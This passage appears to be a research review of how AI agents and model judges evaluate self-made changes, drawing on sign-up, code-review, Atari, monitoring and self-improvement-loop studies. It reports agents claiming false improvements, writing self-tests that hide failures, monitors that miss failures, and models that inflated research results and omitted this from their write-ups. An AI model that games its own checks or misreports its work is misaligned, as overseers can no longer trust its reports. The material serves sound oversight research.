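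The agent, its tools and its task stayed the same, and only the gate changed. One gate kept any change that the agent said was an improvement. Another used a separate, stronger model, which read the agent's summary, every file in full, the changed lines and its own past verdicts. Its instructions were to reject by default, and they included a warning that decorative edits can make a page heavier and reduce sign-ups. The last gate used no model and kept a change only if simulated sign-ups rose. After a rejection, the system restored the last accepted version.

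Each gate had three runs of six rounds. The counts below follow from the rates that Park and Choi report:

| | Agent's own claim | Strong judge | Measured sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes kept, of 18 | 18 | 9 | 8 |
| Kept changes that lowered sign-ups | 10 (56%) | 4 (44%) | 0 |
| Real improvements rejected | 0 of 8 | 3 of 8 (38%) | 0 of 8 |
| Sign-ups at the best point, average | 95 | 100 | 113 |
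| Sign-ups at the end, average | 77 | 87 | 113 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but there was none in 30 of them (56%). The zeros in the last column are true by definition, because that gate used the same measure that defined an improvement.

The strong judge made both kinds of error. It accepted a styled banner with a list of benefits, and sign-ups fell by 23 because the page had become heavier. It rejected two rewrites that it thought had broken some links, although they would have added 15 and 16 sign-ups.

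The pilot's counts are too small to show whether the judge was better than chance. Four regressions among nine accepted changes are consistent with a true regression rate anywhere from about 14% to 79%. If the judge had picked nine of its 18 changes at random, it would have kept at least five of the eight improvements about one time in three.

The measure can also be wrong about what is good for the business. In one round the agent removed email confirmation for new users, which raised simulated sign-ups by 7. The strong judge rejected the change because it would let in unverified accounts. The change counts as one of the judge's three wrongly rejected improvements, but many companies would agree with the judge.

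### From 33 sign-ups to 104, then down to 91

Park and Choi published one run in which the agent's own claim was the gate:

| Round | Change | Sign-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 33 |
| 1 | Removed two steps before the sign-up form | 47 |
| 2 | Wrote a headline about benefits and added a clear button | 95 |
| 3 | Removed a verification step | 104 |
| 4 | Added evidence of the site's popularity above the button | 98 |
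| 5 | Put an email field on the landing page | 97 |
| 6 | Added a quotation from a named customer | 91 |

All six changes follow common advice on web marketing. The page had obvious faults at first, so the changes that sounded right also worked. After the agent fixed those faults, it made its claims just as confidently, but they were no longer correct. A gate based on the sign-up count would have kept the version with 104 sign-ups.

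Park and Choi had seen something similar in a commercial service, where an agent judged its own progress for six weeks. The agent accepted all 57 rounds it evaluated, while visits, sign-ups and payments stayed flat or at zero. They treat this only as the motivation for their experiment, since they had no comparison group.

### The same judge with the requirements in view

Park and Choi also ran a task in which success was visible in the files. The agent had to meet five requirements, such as including an email field, having exactly three steps and using 40 to 80 words of text. Every gate was given the requirements. The strong judge now made no errors, but when changes were kept based on the agent's own claim, half of them achieved nothing.

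In an earlier version of this task, the judge could read only part of its input, and 17% of the changes it accepted achieved nothing. That figure fell to zero when the judge could read everything, including the changed lines and its past verdicts.

Park and Choi conclude that the judge made errors on the first task because of the evidence it had, not because of its quality. The results fit that explanation, but the two tasks also differ in difficulty, since checking for an email field is easier than predicting what visitors will do. The researchers also never showed the strong judge any sign-up counts. It could work out the size of a page from the files, but it didn't know how much the simulated visitors minded a heavy page. A list of earlier changes and their results might have taught it that.

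Another objection is that Park and Choi wrote the simulator and so decided that popular decorations would do harm. They reply that, by some reports, about two-thirds of the ideas experts find plausible have no effect on the target measure or make it worse in real website experiments. This makes the direction of the result believable, but its size still depends on the simulator.

The experiment is a pilot with one synthetic task of this kind, one agent model and three runs per gate. Park and Choi also changed their main definition of an error after registering their plan. The original definition counted only accepted changes with exactly zero effect, and by that definition all three gates score zero. The new one also counts harmful changes, which makes more sense, but they should have settled it beforehand.

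### Fixed reviewers, different evidence

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) came closer to the missing comparison in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*. They kept the same six reviewing models and changed what each could read about 122 code patches by GPT-5.4, 90 of which were bad. One patch to Django was supposed to reject any value other than true or false. Its check looked right, but Python treats the number 1 as equal to true, so the program still accepted 1. Testing the number 1 exposes this error, which a reader can easily miss.

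| Reviewer | Bad patches rejected, notes → test results | Acceptable patches rejected, notes → test results |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% → 98% | 75% → 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 28% → 90% | 19% → 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% → 100% | 62% → 0% |

The "notes" were an organised but unchecked list of the changes and possible omissions. When given the official test results, five of the six reviewers improved on both counts, and larger models were not consistently better.

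This experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reviewers saw results from the same official tests that determined which patches counted as bad. They only had to repeat those results. The experiment shows that even a small model can use decisive evidence, but a team rarely has such evidence for a new change.

Guo and colleagues therefore tried a system that relied on automatic checks, including tests that another model wrote for each patch, and passed undecided cases to the 8B reviewer. The system rejected 76% of the bad patches but also 66% of the acceptable ones. Only 30% of the patches that passed one of the new tests were acceptable, compared with 26% of all patches, so this extra evidence did little to separate good patches from bad ones.

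### A second model or a second source

Two models can also agree on a wrong answer because both read the same outdated record. Suppose a manager approves a change to a database and later withdraws the approval, but a stored copy of the record still shows the approval. Both models read that copy correctly and allow the change.

In September 2026, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, measured the effects of changing the model and changing the source separately. Agents proposed actions such as restarting a job or altering a database, in simulated systems with planted faults. The gate always made two calls to reviewing models and allowed the action only if both approved. One call always went to Qwen3-4B, which read a shared source. The other went to Qwen3-4B or to Phi-4-mini, and read either the shared source or an independently updated one.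 The table shows the share of 849 unsafe proposals that the gate approved:

| | Same source | Independent source |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Different model | 62.9% | 22.9% |

Changing only the source lowered the rate by 40.9 percentage points (95% interval 33 to 48), and changing only the model lowered it by 11.3 points (4 to 22).

Overlapping errors between models don't explain this difference. Zheng and colleagues repeated the test with rule-based reviewers whose own errors were unrelated by design. Two different reviewers still approved 65.9% of unsafe proposals when they read the same source, compared with 22.8% when one of them read the independent source.

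The independent source helped most when only the shared source was out of date. In those cases, two different models approved 81.7% of unsafe proposals with the shared source and 7.3% with the independent one. When every source was out of date, including the independent one, two calls to the same model approved 87.4% of unsafe proposals with one source and 80.5% with two.

With different models, the rate in that second set still fell from 75.3% to 41.4%. But this drop may not mean that Phi-4-mini detected the problem, because it also rejected 62.8% of safe proposals when given the independent source, compared with 31.4% when given the shared one. This strictness lowered the share of tasks that finished safely across the whole benchmark. With two sources, that share was 45.3% for two calls to the same model and only 27.5% for two different models.

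The 40.9 points depend on how often sources go out of date, which Zheng and colleagues chose when they built the benchmark. The reviewing models were also small, with about four billion weights each. A judge has to understand its evidence to benefit from it, and in a separate check on questions about financial tables, the benefit disappeared. Qwen3-4B approved 17% of unsafe answers when it read a corrupted table and 20% when it read the correct one, and Phi-4-mini rejected everything.

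Good evidence can also go out of date before the system acts on it. In 36 trials that Zheng and colleagues ran on a live database, another program changed the records after the last check. All the gates that relied only on models let through the same 12 unsafe actions. A gate that used a single database operation to check every condition and make the change let through none in 216 trials, including those 36. The merge queue for Claude Code repeats its checks for a similar reason.

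### Rules that the code doesn't contain

Sometimes the evidence the judge lacks is a rule. Zietsman (March 2026) planted one bug in each of five short functions and had Claude review each function five times without a specification. Claude found every textbook bug, such as an off-by-one page count, in all five reviews.

Zietsman then planted bugs that break conventions specific to a trade. One function estimated an interest rate between two known points with a straight line, but the bond market's convention is to use logarithms. Claude missed this in all five reviews and raised a concern about sorting instead. In the first attempt at this experiment, comments in the code had stated the conventions, so Claude could check the code against them. Zietsman recognised that these comments acted as a specification and replaced them with neutral ones before the real test.

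A third experiment used four models and five more functions. One function accepted a code for the external cause of an injury as a patient's main diagnosis, which the coding rules forbid. The four models missed this error in all 20 reviews. Another function swapped the fuel reserves required for jets and piston aircraft. Claude said the swapped values were correct in all five of its reviews, while Gemini caught the mistake in all five.

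A different model can therefore supply a missing fact if its training happened to cover that fact, but a team can't know in advance whether it did. Writing the rule down gives every judge, including a fresh copy of the author, something to compare the code with.

Zietsman also wrote executable specifications, which caught every bug. This was almost certain, because Zietsman already knew where the bugs were. The experiments are small, and two of the four models came from Anthropic. Still, the experiments show how a capable reviewer can approve a function that is wrong only by a rule the reviewer has never seen.

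### When the judge already has what it needs

More evidence makes little difference if the judge can already see everything that matters. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, gave six models short programs with their written requirements. Also showing the models the results of running the examples in those requirements lowered the share of correct programs they rejected by only 1.5 percentage points. The choice of model mattered more. Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6% of correct programs, compared with 3.8% for the stronger Claude Opus 5.5.

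In November 2026, Farrag also tested a coding agent that ran on GPT-6.2 Astra and could execute code. It accepted none of 157 buggy programs but rejected 26 of 143 correct ones, or 18.2%. The six models without tools rejected an average of 8.8% of the same correct programs.

Running code did not prevent these false alarms, apparently because the agent seldom ran the original program. According to its logs, it ran commands in 171 of its 300 reviews, but in 168 of those it ran only its own repaired version. Those runs could show that the repair worked, but not that the original was broken. Running the original on the disputed input would have tested the complaint.

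The 18.2% may be too high, because some of the programs labelled correct were wrong. Across the whole study, Farrag found real faults in 79 programs that had passed an earlier check of the labels. Correcting the labels cut the six models' false rejection rate from 10.6% to 3.7% when they gave only a verdict. The 3.7% may be a little too low, because the search for faults focused on programs that reviewers had rejected.

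Evidence also adds little if it repeats what the judge has already noticed. *ProofPatch* (2026) had a model judge whether formal mathematical statements matched their informal versions. The model's accuracy was 84.0% with evidence from a proof checker and 84.5% without it. The model had already flagged 40 of the 47 statements that the checker found to be false or contradictory.

Evidence that looks helpful may not settle the question either. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), judges of article summaries scored 0.552 when they saw a good summary instead of the article, and 0.565 when they saw neither. On another dataset, though, a reference answer raised balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.919. A good summary doesn't show whether a different one is faithful to the article, but a reference answer is more useful when a question has a single right answer.

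### Judges that find the evidence and ignore it

A judge with the right evidence can still give the wrong verdict. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) used four models as judges and gave them tools to inspect an agent's work. They then added a false note to the prompt, claiming that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite of the judge's earlier verdict. The judges reversed up to 40% of their correct verdicts. In one case, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been moved successfully but still failed the work.

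In 67% of these reversals for one Claude judge and 75% for the other, the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion in its own words and then deferred to the note. Even a hesitant remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work led judges to reverse about one in ten correct verdicts.

The note partly resembles an agent's summary saying that it tested its change and everything works. But the false notes claimed an expert's authority, and on four of the five datasets a claim of failure did more damage than a claim of success. On the bug-fixing benchmark, however, false claims of success did more damage. Brown and colleagues also found that telling a judge that there was a fault influenced it much more than asking it to check for one. A prompt for a fresh copy can therefore say what to check and leave out what anyone else concluded.

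A judge may also trust its own beliefs over the evidence. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that models often ignore a reference answer that conflicts with their beliefs. A copy is particularly at risk because it may share the agent's false belief and dismiss a manual that contradicts it.

### When a copy is enough

A fresh copy is enough if it sees everything that decides the verdict, including the request, any special rules and the relevant results, and makes few errors in judging that evidence. It must be able to interpret the evidence and be willing to follow it. Checking that a form has an email field meets these conditions, as does checking that a new version of a configuration file has the required entries.

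A judge usually can't tell whether an edit to the agent's search tool is an improvement just by reading it, because the edit's value depends on how the agent uses the tool. If the judge is a copy of the agent, replacing it with another reviewer would help less than running the edited agent and showing the copy the results.

A copy can also catch what a measurement leaves out. In the sign-up experiment, a sensible gate would have required both a rise in sign-ups and a reviewer's approval. The measurement would have stopped the customer quotation, and the reviewer could have stopped the removal of email verification.

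To find out whether its gate needs a stronger judge or more evidence, a team can test three judges on past changes whose outcomes it knows: a fresh copy of the agent that sees only the files, another fresh copy that also sees the outside evidence, and a stronger model that sees only the files. If adding the evidence corrects more verdicts than using the stronger model does, the team should spend its effort on measurement.

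### What a replication needs

Park and Choi plan to repeat their experiment with more agent models, a second measure based on server records, and different simulator settings, including some that change how often plausible edits help. They also intend to fix the definitions before they start.

The repeat should also have every judge review the same changes. In the pilot, each gate shaped its own runs, so the strong judge never saw the changes in the other gates' runs. Each judge should review every change in three separate sessions, once with the files alone, once with the results of earlier changes added, and once with the measured result of the change itself. The judges should include a fresh copy of the agent, an equally capable model from another developer and a stronger model. Some tasks should involve edits to the agent itself, and the measure should be noisy, as real sign-ups are.

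The pilot is far too small for this. To estimate a 44% error rate to within 10 percentage points, Park and Choi would need about 95 accepted changes. The strong judge accepted three per run, so they would need about 32 runs instead of the three they ran, and more if changes within a run tend to succeed or fail together.

Comparing models takes more data than comparing sources. If the effects were as large as those Zheng and colleagues found, and each condition used its own set of unsafe changes, about 20 changes per condition would usually be enough to detect the benefit of a second source. Detecting the benefit of a second model would take about 260. Researchers running a small study could therefore find that evidence matters and wrongly conclude that the choice of model doesn't.

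## Tests and scores that the agent writes for itself

A test result is outside evidence only if the agent did not write the test. Coding agents usually write tests for their own changes, so they choose which inputs to try and which outputs to call correct. The results still look objective because a program runs the tests and reports a pass or a failure.

Suppose a model wrongly believes that a library function returns a time in seconds, when it returns milliseconds. The model writes code meant to log users out after 600 seconds without activity. To avoid a ten-minute wait, its test replaces the library function with a stand-in that returns 700, then checks that the user is logged out. The test passes because both the code and the stand-in contain the same mistake. In real use, the function returns 700 after 0.7 seconds, so the code logs users out almost immediately. More tests with the same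 stand-in would also pass, but a test that called the real library would fail.

### High self-scores in five Atari games

Guo, Cao and colleagues had seven models write programs that play five old Atari games (*Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, July 2026). In each of ten rounds, the model edited both its program and the tests for it. The self-score, from 0 to 1, was roughly the share of those tests that the program passed. After the last round, the researchers ran the final program on 30 hidden games under conditions the model had not seen, such as a game that sometimes repeats the previous move instead of making the chosen one.

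All 35 pairs of model and game ended with a self-score of at least 0.70, yet 15 of the finished programs did worse than random play. GPT-5.5 gave itself a perfect score in every game:

| Game | Random play | Human | GPT-5.5's program | Its self-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 7.4 | 1.00 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | −21.0 | 1.00 |
| Space Invaders | 148 | 1,669 | 272 | 1.00 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 0 | 1.00 |
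| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 879 | 1.00 |

The count of 15 makes the result look slightly worse than it is, because six of those programs played Pong, where they lost every point but random play wins only about one point every three matches. Eight of the other nine scored at least a third below random play, which is a more serious failure. The models also couldn't write tests for conditions they didn't know about, though a program that plays well should probably still beat random play when the game repeats a few moves.

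### Never finding a good program, or finding one and losing it

Guo and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can end up with a bad program and a high self-score. The agent may never find a good way to play, and its tests are too easy to reveal this. Or it may find one and later edit it away, while changing its tests to fit the new program. In one Breakout run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's program reached 17.6 points, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2. Its self-score stayed near 1.00 throughout, so the agent had no sign that it had discarded its best version.

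The researchers built a gate that tests the old and new versions of the agent's program on hidden games and rejects the new one if it does clearly worse. The agent sees only whether its edit was accepted. On Breakout, the gate raised the final score of all six models tested, for example from 7.9 to 30.0 for Gemini-3-Flash. The gate can keep an agent from losing a good program, but it can't help the agent write one. On Pong, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M2.7 finished at −21 with or without it.

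Rules about the agent's own tests worked less well. One rule forbade the agent to weaken its tests, and another required each new program to beat a trivial one. With four of the six models, both rules led to lower scores than no rule. An agent can obey the first rule by adding strict tests of situations that rarely arise in the game.

The case against self-written tests is weaker in a smaller comparison, in which four models proposed the same number of edits under each gate:

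| Gate | Average final score on Breakout | Average drop from the best version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 | 6.9 |
| The agent's own tests, with the old version restored after a rejection | 13.9 | 0.5 |
| Hidden games | 15.4 | 0.4 |

About four-fifths of the improvement came from letting the agent's own tests block an edit, and the rest came from the hidden games. Self-written tests therefore did better here than the paper's title suggests. In the larger comparison, however, GPT-5.5 scored 7.2 points with the same self-test gate, no better than without a gate. Neither comparison has enough runs to be conclusive.

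Scores on the hidden games could also be misleading. In a longer run, the gate accepted an edit that raised the score on those games from 12.7 to 14.2, while the score on the final evaluation fell from 17.6 to 13.8.

Guo and colleagues also prove a limit on any gate that uses only evidence the agent can see. Let α be the chance that the gate rejects a harmless edit and β the chance that it accepts a harmful one. Then

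α + β ≥ 1 − TV,

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that harmless and harmful edits give to the same observable event. Suppose the only evidence is whether the agent's tests pass, and that 99% of harmless edits and 95% of harmful ones pass. TV is then 0.04, so the two error rates add up to at least 96%. A gate that accepts every edit that passes makes 1% of one error and 95% of the other, and no stricter rule can lower the total. How bad this is in practice depends on how often harmful edits fail the agent's tests, which the theorem doesn't say.

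### Agents that build other agents

In *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), published in November, a model had to build an agent for a business, for tasks such as checking invoices or answering bank customers. Unlike the models in the Atari study, which had to discover how to play, it could ask what was wanted, and it began by questioning a simulated user. It then built the agent, wrote its own benchmark and kept a new version only if the score on that benchmark rose. The researchers then scored the finished agent on cases that the model had never seen.

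In 86 of 132 builds (65%), the builder scored close to the maximum on its own benchmark, on average by the second or third evaluation. In 26 builds, the first version scored at least 0.99, which left almost no room for improvement. The benchmarks had a median of 7.5 test cases. Scores on the held-out tests were much lower. Agents built by Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 0.35 on reviewing documents for compliance and 0.09 on banking.

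Srivastava and colleagues examined 24 steps in which Opus 4.8 tried to improve an agent, leaving out builds that had maxed out their benchmark at the start. They count 17 steps as a test of the self-score:

- in 10, the self-score and the held-out score moved in the same direction;
- in 6, the self-score rose and the held-out score didn't change;
- in 1, they moved in opposite directions.

The internal result predicted the external one in 10 of 17 cases. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about a third to four-fifths. The errors were mostly mild, since the two scores moved in opposite directions at only one step. The self-score was a much less reliable guide to the size of the gains. It rose by an average of 16.9 points per build, while the held-out score rose by 3.2.

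A gain of 3.2 points might still justify the effort, but a larger comparison of 252 builds showed no detectable benefit from this improvement loop. For Opus 5, builds with the loop scored 9.4 points lower on average than builds without it (95% interval −21.0 to 2.2). For GPT-5.5, they scored 2.0 points higher (95% interval −6.0 to 10.0).

Part of the problem may have started in the conversation with the user. Opus 5 uncovered 65% of the requirements that the user would have revealed if asked, more than any other model, while people uncovered 83%. If the builder never learns, for example, that refunds above a certain amount need approval, it leaves that rule out of both the agent and the benchmark. Builds that uncovered more requirements scored higher overall, but mostly because stronger models were better at both asking and building, so the data don't show how much the missing requirements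 lowered the scores.

### When a model can score its own moves

An agent can also score its work step by step, without writing a test. In *S³Gym*, Shi, Tao and colleagues (2026) had seven models play seven text games and state with each move how many points they expected it to earn. The game's program computed the actual points but didn't show them to the model. The table covers about 116,000 moves. "Agreement" is the share of moves for which the model correctly predicted whether the move would earn any points.

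| Game | Agreement | Model expected points, game gave none | Game gave points, model expected none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants vs. Zombies | 88% | 3% | 9% |
| Snake | 88% | 11% | 1% |
| Tetris | 85% | 15% | under 1% |
| Nullify (arithmetic) | 83% | 17% | under 1% |
| Minesweeper | 82% | 6% | 12% |
| Trust Evolution | 67% | 29% | 4% |
| Chess | 50% | 37% | 14% |

Models judged their moves fairly well when the result was visible on the board, as when a snake reaches food, but badly when the result depended on something hidden. In Trust Evolution, for example, the points depend on an opponent's unknown strategy. The models did no better than a coin toss in "Chess", a puzzle in which the model has to infer how pieces move and predict where they will be.

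Even the high figures may overstate the models' skill, because many moves earn no points. If 85% of moves in a game earn none, a judge that always predicts zero will match the game's score 85% of the time. The models also gave their scores before seeing what the move did, so the experiment tests prediction and is weaker evidence of how well they judge finished work.

When a model's judgements of its own play agreed more with the game, it did not improve more at the next evaluation (the correlation was −0.01). Each evaluation was only three games, though, so chance could have hidden a modest link. The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on moves it had played and scored itself. Its Trust Evolution score rose from 0 to as high as 30, but its Plants vs. Zombies score fell from 23 to 6 after the first update and never recovered. Possible causes of the fall include bad self-judgements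 and practice games with easier rules than the evaluation.

### Checks that stay silent after a failure

Some agents write a program that then runs without them, such as one that adds and removes servers as demand changes. The agent can include runtime checks that raise an alarm and call it back if something goes wrong. These checks determine whether anyone reconsiders a change later, but they aren't used to decide whether to keep it in the first place.

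In November 2026, Cao, Deng and Kersting tested such checks in *Blind to What They Can Fix*. Agents first improved their programs until they scored well. The researchers then changed the environment in ways that still left the task possible, and counted a program as failing if its performance fell below half its original level. A check missed the failure if it raised an alarm in fewer than five of ten runs. The main agent was Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running on GPT-6.1 Sol. For comparison, the researchers used a simple rule that raises an alarm when a program achieves less than half its usual number of successes.

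| Task | Failures missed by Codex's checks | Failures missed by the simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 52% | 7% |
| Kangaroo (another Atari game) | 55% | 9% |
| Managing servers | 64% | 8% |
| Daily reports from app data (AppWorld) | 89% | not applicable |
| Craftax (a survival game) | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

In Seaquest, a submarine rescues divers. One of Codex's programs checked that the number of divers on board rose by one whenever the submarine reached a diver. The researchers then made the divers swim away. The submarine never reached another diver, so the check had nothing to test and reported no problem as rescues fell to zero. Codex had checked the mechanism its program relied on, but not whether the program was still rescuing anyone.

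The missing alarms mattered because Codex could usually fix the problem. When the researchers called it back without saying what had changed, it repaired 69 of the 77 Seaquest failures that had raised no alarm, all 37 such failures in managing servers and all 55 in AppWorld. In simulated ten-day deployments, the Seaquest programs that failed kept 35% of their normal value if nobody called Codex, 46% if only their own checks could call it, and 86% if someone called it on the day of the change.

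The "half or more" miss rates are averages with large uncertainty. Five changes to Seaquest caused 187 of its 295 failures. When Cao and colleagues pooled all the standard programs and allowed for the small number of changes, only AppWorld's miss rate was clearly above one half. They had chosen AppWorld's definition of failure after two earlier definitions produced too few failures. They then registered the new definition in advance and repeated the test with 16 new programs, whose checks missed 95% of failures.

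### Inability or instructions

The standard instructions told the agent to check whatever its rules relied on. For Seaquest, they didn't mention that the program would run alone or that an alarm would call the agent back. Cao and colleagues added a paragraph explaining that nobody would be watching and that only a failed check could bring the agent back. They had predicted that Codex would go on missing failures, and they were wrong:

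| Author and task | Missed with standard instructions | Missed with the added paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, Seaquest | 69% | 6% |
| Codex, AppWorld | 95% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, AppWorld | 94% | 84% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5, AppWorld | 51% | 87% |
| gemma-4-31B, AppWorld | 86% | 100% |

The instructions therefore explain nearly all of Codex's misses. In Seaquest, the improvement came from checking that rescues kept happening within a time limit. All 16 new programs included this check, and without it they would have missed 70%. In AppWorld, where a program can't detect whether its report is correct, Codex compared the answers to independent requests for data.

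It is less clear which part of the paragraph helped. The Seaquest version explained the stakes, but it also told Codex to write checks that would fail when the program could no longer do its job, which comes close to describing the missing check. Knowing that an alarm exists was not enough, because the standard AppWorld instructions already said that nobody checks the report and that a failed check raises an alarm, and Codex still missed 95% there.

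The open models seem to have a real gap in ability. (Mistral's 51% is misleadingly low, because half of its standard programs raised an alarm every day, even when nothing had changed.) The researchers also showed agents unlabelled records of past runs and asked whether the environment had changed. Codex said yes for all 24 failing AppWorld days and for none of the 16 normal ones. Qwen, Mistral and gemma said yes for 62%, 50% and 10% of their failing days. A model that can't recognise a failure in these records is unlikely to write a check for one, however clear the instructions.

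A fresh session didn't help with writing checks. When the researchers asked separately for a program to monitor Seaquest, the original author's monitor missed 27% of the failures, and one from a fresh session of the same model missed 33%. The checks that Codex had written along with its programs missed 52%, so asking for a monitor as a separate task made more difference than who wrote it.

Instructions can also make an agent's checks too sensitive. When told to record every kind of object and the range of every number, Codex wrote monitors that missed no failures but raised an alarm in 99.8% of normal games. A team that changes its instructions therefore has to measure both how many failures the agent's checks report and how often they raise an alarm when nothing is wrong. It can create failures for this test by breaking the environment on purpose, as Cao and colleagues did.

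### Write-ups that oversell

Better instructions would help less if an agent knows that its evidence is weak and presents it as strong. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found signs of this in October 2026 (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a new training method. It compared their work with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

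Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for its slower training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models had inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until one came out well. If the scores of such runs vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's true mean.

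The agent that made the mistake about milliseconds believed its test, but the records of these two models' work show that both recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model being trained. Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups described their methods in detail but barely acknowledged the existing work they drew on. Owen and Bye leave open whether the models were cheating, confused or just inconsistent.

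Newer models did better, but their write-ups had similar problems. GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the human method in training, got the best score by partly rebuilding it and didn't mention where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 presented one change as its main novelty, though that change contributed little to its score. These results come from one research task, so they don't show how often agents oversell their work.

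A person, a copy of the agent or another company's model would have had little chance of noticing the reruns from these write-ups alone. Epoch's researchers had to check the underlying work to find them. A gate could make that easier by fixing the number of training runs in advance and using software that the agent can't edit to record the result of every run.

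## What happens when the verdicts steer many rounds of change

The models in Epoch AI's test inflated their results by choosing the best of many similar training runs. A loop that keeps the highest-scoring edit inflates its results the same way in every round, even if the agent isn't trying to oversell its work. Each round also builds on the edit kept in the previous one, so the judge's errors affect which edits the agent tries next. A judge that is accurate enough to assess one change may therefore not be accurate enough to guide a hundred changes in a row.

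### The best-looking of ten equal edits

Suppose an agent writes ten equally good versions of a prompt, and each version's test score has a standard error of 3 points. On average, the winner will look 4.6 points better than it is. For N equally good versions, Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the rule

overstatement = m × standard deviation of the errors,

where m is the average highest value among N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.03 for four versions, 1.54 for ten and 1.77 for sixteen. If the versions differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real and the overstatement is smaller.

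Adding judges reduces the overstatement, but the tastes they share limit the reduction. In one of Arbuzov's examples, judges score 20 models that each have a true success rate of 50%, and the model with the top score wins. With a single judge, the winner's success rate appears to be 89%. With ten judges whose tastes are unrelated, it appears to be 66%. If the judges' tastes have a correlation of 0.9, ten judges lower the figure only to 74%, and no number of them would lower it below 71%.

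Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in loops where Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, scored them on a small set of tasks and kept the best one if it beat the current version. Hu and Tang also scored the results on 600 tasks not used in the choice. After the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction, 4–39% of new versions were real improvements. When the model chose using 16 tasks, the final version scored 13 to 20 points higher on those tasks than on the 600 others. With 256 tasks, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

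The problem was worse when the model started from a good instruction, because there was little left to gain. The table shows the average of four runs with Qwen3.5-4B, in percentage points:

| Task and number of test items | Gain the loop reported | Gain on other items |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting questions by type, 16 | 12.5 | −2.2 |
| Sorting questions by type, 256 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Sorting bank customers' messages, 16 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
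| Sorting bank customers' messages, 256 | 3.3 | 1.8 |

In theory, a loop can get steadily worse while its log shows only gains. Suppose every edit an agent proposes lowers its true score by 1 point, and each comparison uses fresh tasks and has a standard error of 3 points. About 37% of the edits will look like improvements by chance. Over 20 rounds of one edit each, the agent will accept about seven edits and lose about 7 points, while the gains in its log will total about 15 points.

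Reusing tasks seems to partly protect a loop from this. If a version wins by luck, later edits have to beat its high score on the same tasks. In one of Hu and Tang's settings, the loop stagnated rather than collapsed. Its own score rose by 12.5 points, while its real accuracy ended 0.6 points below the start, a drop that could be chance.

Stricter acceptance rules did not help over whole runs. Two models lost 7 and 12 points of real improvement on sorting questions when edits had to show a statistically significant gain, because the rule also rejected good edits. Scoring the first and current versions on 64 tasks never used to choose edits worked better as a check on progress. It used a tenth of the loop's nominal test budget and removed the average bias from the reported gain. But single estimates were still off by about 6 points, so a team would need several hundred tasks to confirm a gain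 of a few points.

### A higher score from a worse agent

More test tasks reduce noise, but a loop can also go wrong when its measurements contain no noise at all. In October 2026, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, proved that a series of updates can raise a time-limited score at every step while the true score falls at every step. The smallest example in their construction has two tasks and one update:

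| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Task A | Right, but after the time limit | Right, within the limit |
| Task B | Right, but after the time limit | Wrong |
| Score with the time limit | 0 | 1 |
| True score | 2 | 1 |

The gate accepts the new version because its score has risen from 0 to 1. The score doesn't show that the old version would have solved both tasks with more time.

The same trade can be repeated. Suppose there are 2k tasks, and version i answers i of them correctly and quickly, 2k − 2i correctly but slowly, and i wrongly. Each update makes one slow answer fast and another slow answer wrong. With ten tasks, five accepted updates raise the time-limited score from 0 to 5 and lower the true score from 10 to 5.

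This proves that such a decline is possible, but doesn't show how often it happens. The danger is realistic because agent benchmarks usually have time or cost limits, and an agent may learn to give up early on hard tasks. Moser and colleagues recommend a fixed limit in each round and an occasional test with a larger one, which would reveal the loss in this example. They leave open how fast an agent could decline if it adapted to the schedule of those tests.

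They also prove that without such limits, no automated gate that always reaches a verdict can accept every real improvement and nothing else. Their counterexample is a program that runs the gate on itself, then fails if the gate accepts it and works if the gate rejects it. A time limit rules out this counterexample, because a program that has to run the whole gate can't finish in time. But the limit also prevents the gate from recognizing correct work that takes too long to run.

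### Record internal scores and a flat leaderboard

In a training run from June 2026, an internal score lost its value, and the loop detected this. In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) let agents improve a Nemotron model with 30 billion weights for a public logic-puzzle competition. In each of four rounds, eight agents started from the same human-checked training setup. One ran it as a baseline, and the others each tried a different kind of change. Another agent collected the results, and yet another rewrote the search plan for the next round.

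| Round | Best internal score | Competition leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

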